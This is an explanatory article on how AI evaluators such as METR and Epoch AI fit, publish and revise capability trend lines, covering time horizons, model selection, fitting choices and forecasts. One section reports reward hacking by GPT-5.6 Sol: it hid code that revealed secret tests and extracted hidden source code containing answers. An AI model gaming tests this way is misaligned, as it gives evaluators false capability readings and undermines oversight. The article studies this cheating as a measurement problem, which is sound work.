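# How AI evaluators publish and revise capability trend lines

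## What a capability trend line shows and who publishes one

A capability trend line is fitted to the test scores of successive AI models, plotted against their release dates. Its slope is a rate of progress. The best-known lines come from evaluators, organisations that test AI models rather than build them, and publish the results. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, first published the most widely discussed graph in March 2025. It measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks the model can handle. Forecasters extend such lines to estimate when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work, and at least one developer has written a rate of progress into its safety policy.

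The graphs keep changing because evaluators add new models, replace tests that have become too easy for the best models, and correct their own mistakes. Any of these can move the trend line. To follow these changes, it helps to know how evaluators calculate a rate of progress from test results.

### From scores to a rate

The evaluator needs a score and a release date for each model. METR uses the date the developer first publicly announced the model. Many trend lines include only frontier models, meaning those that had the best score on the measure when they were released, because readers can learn little about the progress of the best systems from a small, cheap model, even a new one.

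The choice of vertical axis matters more than it seems to. On an ordinary axis, a quantity that keeps doubling hugs the floor for years and then shoots up, and the early points are unreadable. A logarithmic axis gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. Steady doubling then looks like a straight line. The evaluator fits

$$\log(\text{score}) = a + b \times \text{date}$$

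and gets the doubling time, the time in which the fitted quantity doubles, as $\log 2 / b$. If the line climbs from 5 minutes to 40 minutes in 21 months, that is three doublings, so the doubling time is seven months. Seven months is the same slope as growth by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

Trend lines work poorly for the most common kind of score, the percentage of questions a model gets right. A percentage cannot keep doubling, and once models approach 100% the line flattens whether or not progress has slowed. An evaluator who wants a line that runs for years needs a scale with no maximum, so METR chose to measure capability in human working time.

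### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a fitted curve gives the model a stated chance of success, usually 50%. Evaluators calculate it in four steps.

First, skilled people attempt each task in a fixed set (the task suite), and the evaluator records how long the successful attempts took. METR uses the geometric mean of these times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. This time, called the human baseline, serves as the task's length. Second, the model attempts each task several times through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and runs it step by step. Third, the evaluator marks each attempt as a success or failure and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. Fourth, the evaluator finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

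The curve is a logistic function, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. In the paper that introduced the measure, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, give it as

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is the slope, which sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half.

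The formula is easier to handle as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With natural logarithms it becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

An 80% chance means odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. Setting the right-hand side equal to 4 and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Take a model with $h = 120$ minutes and $\beta = 0.6$. The exponent is 1.67, a quarter raised to that power is about 0.099, and the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. So a "two-hour" model is dependable, in this fairly weak sense of dependable, only on tasks that take a person 12 minutes. A second model with the same 50% horizon and a steeper slope would look quite different:

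| Human time for the task | Predicted success, β = 0.6 | Predicted success, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 70% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 20% |
| 20 hours | 20% | 9% |

(Anyone redoing this from published code should check the base of the logarithm. A slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is what base 2 gives, has to be divided by 0.693 before it goes into the formula, and the 80% horizon then comes out at 24 minutes.)

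Real slopes can be steeper than 0.6. Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. The ratio of about 4 implies a $\beta$ close to 1. If the same curve held up to 99%, the model's 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page with the current graph, explains that measuring them would require many more very short tasks and that a few broken tasks could swing the result.

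The name "time horizon" is easy to misread, and the same page addresses several misreadings. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work on its own. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the problem, such as a freelancer or a new hire, who can take much longer than an experienced employee. A thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon does not show that a model can do two hours of, say, legal work.

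The 50% success rate could mean that the model always solves half of the tasks at that length, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR's figures for GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, fall between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Models also regularly complete some tasks well above their horizon and fail some well below it. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the data, incorrectly describes the measure at the start as the "longest task that the model can complete", although its methodology section further down defines it correctly.

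The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for the model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on the graph. A model whose horizon passes through the flat range will seem to improve suddenly.

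### METR's result of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people from one minute to around 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. The other 66 were new tasks that take between 1 and 30 seconds. One of the shortest involves identifying which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task involves finding a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one involves speeding up a financial backtesting tool thirtyfold. People made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

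METR added the tiny tasks so that the trend line could include models from before 2023, which failed every task longer than a minute. An earlier version of the analysis used only the longer tasks and only models from 2023 and 2024. It gave a doubling time of about six months with very wide error bars, and about three months when the researchers kept only the 2024 models. That was too little history to extrapolate from. The new tasks were short enough for GPT-2 and GPT-3 to complete some of them, which extended the line back by four years.

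Over the full period, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The interval shows how much the estimate could differ by chance, mainly because of which tasks and attempts ended up in the sample. The 80% horizon was far shorter for every model but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days. The researchers also noted that the newest models sat above the line and that progress might have sped up in 2024, though the gap was hard to distinguish from noise. As a check, they ran the same method on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real programming fixes, and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They attributed much of the difference to time estimates that were too short for the easiest fixes.

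The slope of the trend line is more reliable than its height. If the suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon rises together, and the line moves up without changing slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

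METR argued in its plain-language post about the paper, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, that if all the horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the date at which models reach a given task length would move by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months per doubling. This holds only if the error is the same size for old and new models. An error that grows over time changes the slope, so the forecast can be off by much more.

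Kwa and colleagues extended the line and projected that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. METR (2026) published the first large revision of these figures in January 2026. It used a bigger task suite and put the doubling time for the whole series at 196 days.

### The publishers and what they plot

METR still plots 50% and 80% horizons against release date and updates the graph as it finishes measuring models. Since May 2026, the page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite then in use, TH1.1. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November 2026 update, introduced a newer suite, TH2. Its full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

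Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, plots a composite index, which is one score computed from many benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) drew on 41 benchmarks as of June 2026 and places models on a common scale even when they took different tests. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A doubling time would be meaningless for the ECI because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, so a score of 160 is not twice a score of 80. Like METR's formula, the ECI draws on item response theory, a branch of exam statistics, and a model's ECI score corresponds roughly to $\log h$ in METR's formula. A straight line in ECI points is thus the counterpart of a straight line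 on METR's logarithmic axis. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

The company Artificial Analysis compares AI models for people choosing which one to use. It runs a set of benchmarks itself and combines the results into its Intelligence Index, which it plots against release date, price and speed. It replaces some benchmarks from time to time and gives the index a new version number when it does, so a score means little without its version number.

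The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and developers often let it test models before release. It concentrates on dangerous capabilities such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute grouped several years of results by subject. For hacking, it used METR's idea of measuring progress by the length of the tasks that models could complete, where length is the time an expert would need.

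Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, measures which answers people prefer. Visitors to its site type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into chess-style ratings. A model rated 100 points above another is expected to win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties. Arena mainly publishes a ranking, but a line through its top ratings over time shows how strongly voters prefer new models to old ones. That preference is related to capability but can also reflect style.

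Stanford's AI Index is an annual report that mostly compiles results from elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues describe it as tracking many benchmarks, including the date on which models reached human level on each. It has a separate curve for each benchmark, limited by that test's maximum score, and gives no single rate of progress. The report is useful for looking up past results but not for following recent developments.

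### Forecasts and safety policies that rest on the lines

The obvious use of a trend line is forecasting. In January 2026, when the best model's 50% horizon was about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. Thirteen months at a seven-month doubling time multiplies five hours by about 3.6, which gives 18 hours. Cotra forecast 24 hours because the recent trend might have been faster than the long-run one, and put the 80th percentile at around 40. By March the forecast already looked too low. METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous leader, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised the guess to over 100 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was weak evidence by itself, because its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also considered cruder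 evidence, such as the model having solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest tasks at least once.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also draws on METR's concept and data in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon surpass people. Naam points this out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) and thinks it is a bad foundation. Naam compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their models do with the companies' own internal work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

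A 33-fold gap is less damaging to a forecast than it sounds if it stays constant, because it equals five doublings, or about three years at the 2025 rate. It also compares tidy benchmark tasks with messy office work, a difference METR warns about. Naam's more serious argument is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations. If that continued, the trend line would have the wrong slope for real work as well as the wrong height, though four months is a short period to judge from.

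The other use of trend lines is in safety policies, where they can have direct consequences. Many developers have promised to add safeguards when their models reach certain capabilities. Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for the speed of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions: Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. Testing the first condition requires measuring the slope of a trend line and dividing it by the slope from that earlier period.

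METR did roughly that in November, using AECI, an internal version of Epoch's index. It found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before October 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already, while Anthropic had said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI) gives the interval for METR's estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so the speed-up could be well short of double. The estimate also depends on the earlier period used for comparison, which Mowshowitz gives as March 2024 to October 2025 and Cotra as the twelve months before October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October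 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the rest of the assessment.

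## Choosing which models and test runs go on the graph

Before fitting a trend line, an evaluator has to decide which models to test, which settings and scaffold to give them, which test runs to count, and which of the resulting points to fit. The finished line doesn't show these choices, but a single scoring rule can move a model's point by more than two years' worth of progress.

### Which models get tested

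METR's rule is to publish its time-horizon estimate for any public model once it can stand behind the estimate. An evaluator that decided case by case would be tempted to publish the exciting results and withhold the dull ones, which would make its trend line too high. METR does publish dull results. In September 2025, it posted a horizon of about 1 hour 45 minutes for Claude Opus 4.1, when the record was about 2 hours 15 minutes (METR, 2025). Its update log also includes gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in the same week as the stronger GPT-5. These entries are evidence against the claim, made in the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, that METR adds only models it expects to push the frontier.

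METR warns readers not to treat the graph as a complete record of the most capable models. Its staff have limited time, and one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. They give priority to tests that feed into assessments of the risks from autonomous AI, and sometimes they test a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. For open-weight models, METR also has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, because some of the tasks are private. In August 2026, the page with the graph listed three recent models without an estimate: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

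The last entry in the graph's update log, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, is dated May 8, 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that it was still the last entry on October 6. METR evaluated at least three other models in those five months but had added none of them to the graph by October. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR concluded that the tasks could not put an upper limit on its abilities. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Three weeks later, METR (2026) reported on Claude Opus 5.5 after testing it on five tasks.

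The missing models are a biased sample. Mythos 5 was among the strongest models of its time, and METR lacked enough hard tasks to measure it. Anyone who extended the line in October therefore lacked the newest and probably highest points. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

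Access also limits what an evaluator can measure before a model's release. Anthropic gave METR ten business days with each of the two models METR assessed in September, barely longer than a full time-horizon evaluation takes. Developers may also want to influence the text. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed this requirement and said the review had not changed its conclusions. It also said it was free to publish any part that depended only on information that had since become public.

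Epoch AI's composite index does not require a full set of results for every model, but the fewer benchmark results a model has, the more its score depends on which benchmarks were used. If any single benchmark would misplace a model by about 5 points on the index, and the errors were independent, using four benchmarks would reduce the typical error to 2.5 points, or about two months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Using 16 would reduce it to 1.25 points. Readers of any such index therefore need to know the minimum number of benchmarks it requires. Artificial Analysis has less of this problem because it runs its own set of benchmarks.

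Who ran the tests also matters. A developer that supplies its own scores has chosen the settings and may have chosen which scores to supply. The 212 scores for Mythos 5.1 gave METR much more data than it could have collected in ten days, but they came from Anthropic. An evaluator that mixes developers' scores with its own should label each score's source, because readers can mistake a change in the mix for a change in the models. The UK AI Security Institute does its own testing, so its coverage depends partly on which developers give it early access.

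Finally, a point on a graph is more useful to readers if the model is named, because outsiders can't retest a model they can't identify. Epoch AI names the models it tests even when the results are unflattering. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, nor did four others. By contrast, METR's graph of progress inside Anthropic, which was the basis for METR's November finding of a speed-up, gave some models labels such as "Model 2" and "Model 4", so readers had to guess what they were. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of them had the same dates as public models and took them to be other versions of those models.

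### Settings and scaffolds

One model name can cover several versions and settings. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final version and one it called "railfree". Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how long they work through a problem before answering. Higher effort usually raises both the score and the cost. Artificial Analysis gives some models a separate entry for each effort setting, so one release can have several scores. If an evaluator plots new models at their maximum setting and old ones at their default, part of the trend line's slope comes from the change in settings.

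METR chooses a scaffold for each model from a group that includes ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result, and Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Giving each model the scaffold that suits it best is the right way to measure what the best available AI system could do on a given date. It is less suitable for measuring how much the models themselves improved, because better scaffolds also raise the trend line. Using one scaffold for every model would remove that effect, but a newer model may do badly in a scaffold designed for an older one.

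METR makes these choices on a development set, a small group of tasks that it keeps separate from the test set. Staff run the model on the development set, pick the scaffold, and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability before running the test set. This keeps the choice of scaffold from inflating the test score. If ten equally good scaffolds each gave the model a 50% chance on each of 100 tasks, luck alone would typically move each score by about 5 percentage points, and the best of the ten would score around 58% on average. An evaluator that tried all ten on the test tasks and reported only the best score would therefore overstate the model's performance by about 8 points on average.

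Each run also has a limit on time and on tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. A run that hits the limit counts as a failure even if the model was close to finishing, so METR checks afterward whether the model had enough tokens. This check matters more as models get better at using long runs, because a limit that didn't affect one generation can lower the next one's scores and flatten the trend line even if models are still improving.

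### Which runs count

METR launches six independent runs of every task. In theory the roughly 1,000 runs could finish in a day, but staff have to restart some of them when the software running them fails or a task needs repair. With each restart, staff make a small decision about which results to count. If reviewers look for broken tasks mainly among the failures, they will correct some undeserved failures without correcting undeserved successes, which will bias the score upward.

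Removing bad runs may change the result only modestly. In a forum comment, tdko gives GPT-5's horizon as 137 minutes as published and 161 minutes without spurious failures. The difference is less than a quarter of a doubling, or about seven weeks of progress at METR's original seven-month doubling time.

Once the reviewers have finished, each run becomes a row in a table that lists the model, the task, how long the task takes a human, and whether the model succeeded. According to Fithian, METR then weights the rows so that large families of related tasks count for less. The 228 tasks in TH1.1 belong to 79 families, and the weighting uses a square root, so a family of 16 tasks counts about as much as four unrelated tasks. Without this, a model that happened to be good at one kind of puzzle could gain a lot from a family with many versions of it.

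Six runs of one task also give less information than six independent runs would, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. If the correlation between two runs of the same task were 0.5, six runs would give as much information as 1.7 independent ones. More runs therefore cannot make up for a shortage of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in METR's original suite, the range in which the best models of 2025 had their horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60% of runs on tasks of one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. With so few tasks, a reviewer's ruling on one or two of them can visibly move a model's point on the graph.

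### Runs in which the model cheated

Reviewers' hardest decisions are about reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. It might exploit a bug in the test environment or use a forbidden method. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find such runs, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide the scores. Reading the model's reasoning also helps, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) notes that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

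METR's standard practice is to count a cheating run as a failure. This worked tolerably while cheating was uncommon. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. On another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

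| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or 32 months of progress at seven months per doubling. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the first rule. Under the last rule, it is far ahead of both. The estimate is so sensitive partly because it depends heavily on a few long tasks. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more.

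Discarding the runs in which a model cheats can bias its measured success rate. Suppose that in six runs of a task, a model succeeds honestly once, fails honestly twice and cheats three times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 67% if cheating counts as success. The 33% is right only if, without cheating, the model would have done as well in those three runs as it did in the honest ones. A model that cheats when it is stuck would have done worse, so discarding the runs overstates its success rate. And if a model cheats in all six runs, discarding them removes the task completely. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide.

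Counting cheats as failures can instead understate a model's ability, because the model may take a shortcut on a task it could have solved. It would still be the natural default for a graph about useful work, since a customer who asked for a working program can't use a fake one.

However, any cheating run that reviewers miss still counts as a success under this rule, so a model that hides its cheating better gets a longer horizon.

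The rate of cheating also differs between models, which can change the slope of a trend line. If the rate were constant, any of the three rules would shift all the points by a similar amount. METR believes the rate also depends on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. An evaluator could rerun the tasks with firmer instructions, but the new model would then have taken a slightly different test than the older models did.

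METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. Relying on the trend is reasonable for a safety assessment that has to reach some conclusion, but it means nobody can cite the judgment as evidence that the trend continued. METR published all three figures, which lets readers see how much the figure depends on the rule.

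### Fitting only the models that set a record

Evaluators often fit the trend line only to frontier models, since a line through every point would depend on which weaker models they happened to test. For example, METR added several DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025. A batch of weaker models like that can pull down the recent end of an all-model line even if the best systems are improving as fast as ever. For a similar reason, when METR changed suites in January 2026, it did not re-estimate models that had been far from the frontier at release.

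Picking the highest measured scores also tends to pick the luckiest, because measured scores contain luck. Suppose five models all have a true horizon of two hours, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4. The first model will score around two hours, but by the fifth, the record will typically be around three hours, even though the models haven't improved. Half a doubling is a realistic size for the total error, since Metavert lists METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 as 2.7 to 10.4 hours, which implies about that much. The bias on METR's graph should be smaller than in this example because all the models take the same tasks. If the tasks are too easy, every score rises together, which doesn't favor any one model.

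The slope can be wrong too. In this invented example, an evaluator tests a new model every two months, and the true horizon doubles every eight months:

| Month | True horizon | Measured horizon | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 min | 60 min | Yes |
| 2 | 71 min | 101 min | Yes |
| 4 | 85 min | 60 min | No |
| 6 | 101 min | 71 min | No |
| 8 | 120 min | 170 min | Yes |
| 10 | 143 min | 143 min | No |

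Of the six measurements, two are too high by half a doubling, two are too low by the same amount, and two are right. A line through all six points gives the correct doubling time of eight months. The three models that set records include both of those measured too high and neither of those measured too low. A line through only these three gives a doubling time of 5.8 months and a month-10 horizon of 225 minutes instead of 143.

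Over a long series, plotting only record scores usually distorts the slope of the trend line less than its height. If the evaluator tests models at a steady pace and the errors stay the same size, the records are too high by a roughly constant amount, which leaves the slope about right. The slope of a short series is less reliable because the first model sets a record whatever it scores, so that point isn't biased upward like the later ones. The slope also becomes too steep if the evaluator starts testing more models a year, or if the measurements get noisier as the models improve. Developers who test many variants privately and release the best scorer add to the bias.

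A record-only line also stays the same when later models fail to beat the record. If the evaluator in the example tested ten more models over the next year and none beat 170 minutes, the line would still show a doubling time of 5.8 months. The only sign of the stall would be a lack of new points, which is easy to miss when a trend line runs through the graph. Plotting the other models in a paler color makes the stall easier to see, and so does extending the axis to the date of the latest test.

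To keep the focus on the frontier without selecting for luck, the evaluator can decide which models qualify before seeing their scores, for instance by taking the most capable release from each leading developer. Or it can use half the tasks to identify the record-setting models and the other half to score them, so that luck on the first half does not inflate their scores. Splitting the tasks makes the scores less precise, which is a serious drawback when a suite has only a handful of long tasks.

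The choice of points can matter even when noise is not the main concern. dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph of progress inside Anthropic in several ways, including with only public models and with only Anthropic's Opus models. dprkay thought the data fit a one-time jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. That figure is well inside the interval around METR's estimate of a doubling, so the data do not rule out either reading. However, 1.63 is below the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

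## Fitting the line and stating how uncertain it is

After plotting the points, the evaluator must choose the trend line's starting date and shape, then state how far off the result could be. On METR's graph, the starting date matters most because it changes the doubling time by more than a factor of two.

### The period

In March 2025, the starting date hardly mattered. Kwa and colleagues estimated the growth rate from 2023 on, without the tiny tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, and it came within 11% of the rate since 2019. Ten months later, the choice had become important. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the post that introduced the TH1.1 suite, gave three doubling times for the same series. The table below extends each of them from the horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025:

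| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon in November 2026 | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours | February 2027 |

METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. Both of the other doubling times lie outside it, so the choice of period changes the forecast more than the kind of error the interval covers. METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure, which covers the shortest period. TH1.1 could not have shown which forecast was right, because all three put the November 2026 horizon above 16 hours, where METR considers the suite unreliable.

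A fit over many years averages across real changes in speed, while a fit over a short period depends on a few points. For $n$ models spread evenly over $T$ years, with a typical scatter of $\sigma$ around the line, the slope's standard error (its typical error from chance) is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{12}\,\sigma}{T\sqrt{n}}$$

Halving the period also halves the number of models, so the standard error grows by a factor of $2^{1.5}$, or 2.8. Starting in 2024 instead of 2023 cut METR's series from three years to two, which by this formula raises the standard error by more than 80%.

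Fitting a line to a shorter period is even riskier. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time on METR's suite at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but the 2025 figure covered less than eight months.

Forecasters who stay close to the long-run rate can also be wrong, as Cotra was in forecasting 24 hours for the end of 2026. The 89-day rate would have given about 110 hours, close to Cotra's revised guess.

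An evaluator who tries several starting dates and keeps the steepest line will find a speed-up even when progress is steady. It is safer to choose the date for a reason independent of the fit, as Epoch AI does when it splits its series at the first reasoning models. METR publishes all three rates, which also works if readers quote more than the fastest one.

### The shape of the trend

Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic axis means assuming that the doubling time never changes. On the page with the graph, METR defends this choice by citing the March 2025 paper, in which an exponential fitted the horizons far better than a linear trend, which adds the same number of minutes every year, or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic trend, which would level off, because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential,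 so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

In August 2026, the page still based this case on models released up to March 2025, although METR had added more than 15 newer ones to the graph. Those newer models make it difficult to choose a shape for the line. METR's doubling time gets shorter the later the fit begins, which could mean that the line bends steadily upward, so that the doubling time keeps shrinking, or that it has a single kink, after which the doubling time stays at its new value.

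Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used the TH1.1 data to compare four paths that models' ability might follow over time: ordinary exponential growth, a quadratic curve that keeps steepening, a power law that could bend either way, and an S-curve that levels off. The analysis was Bayesian, so it combined prior assumptions with the data to give a probability for each possible answer. Each task had its own difficulty, which depended partly on how long the task takes humans and partly on chance.

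All four fitted about equally well, with nearly identical scores for predicting data left out of the fit. Their forecasts were very different. The S-curve almost never reached a horizon of one month. For the others, Moss gave these dates, with 95% ranges:

| Path | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
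| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

(Moss seems to count a calendar month of about 720 hours, more than four times METR's working month, so these dates are later than those in the previous table.)

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimated date stayed where the prior assumptions had put it, so the data contained almost no information about it.

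Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, replied that the data go back to 2019 and that most of the other shapes would probably fit the early models badly. Moss added the older models and found that the four shapes still scored about the same, although the series had a visible kink that no smooth curve fit well. Moss thought a line with a kink looked better than a straight line but did not fit a kinked line to the data.

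METR's comparison and Moss's are compatible. METR ruled out linear growth and a hyperbola, and Moss showed that gentler bends remain possible. A small bend is hard to detect early but makes a large difference later. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first two doublings then take 11.4 months instead of 12, a difference no current test suite could detect. The first ten take 39 months instead of 60, and the horizon becomes infinite by month 60.

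Some forecasters expect growth to become faster than exponential. In a January 2026 note for METR on the limits of the measure, Kwa said there is a good argument that this must eventually happen, because an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. The AI Futures Project's model has a setting for how quickly the doubling times shorten. According to Kwa, changing this setting can move the date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value. An evaluator who extends a trend line more than a year or so ahead should therefore also give the dates for at least one other curve shape.

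### Whether the method forces a straight line

*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's method almost guarantees a straight line. It claims that once the analyst assumes a logistic curve for each model, a new model that solves one more task is nearly certain to continue the trend. As evidence, the post calculates horizons from each model's overall accuracy, ignoring which tasks the model solved, and gets much the same line.

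The author is right that accuracy and horizon contain much the same information. METR's original tasks run from one second to 30 hours, a span of about 17 doublings. If the tasks were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of length would contain 6% of them. A model that solved every task shorter than its horizon and none longer would therefore gain 6 percentage points of accuracy each time its horizon doubled. Real models come close. A commenter on the post gives overall accuracies of 66% for o3 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizons on that suite were 94 and 289 minutes. The gain is 9 points over 1.6 doublings, or 5.6 points per doubling.

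The formula for the horizon does not include the release date. The line is straight only if accuracy rises at a steady pace, and the method does not ensure that. If the next model had solved one more task but been released a year late, its point would have fallen below the line.

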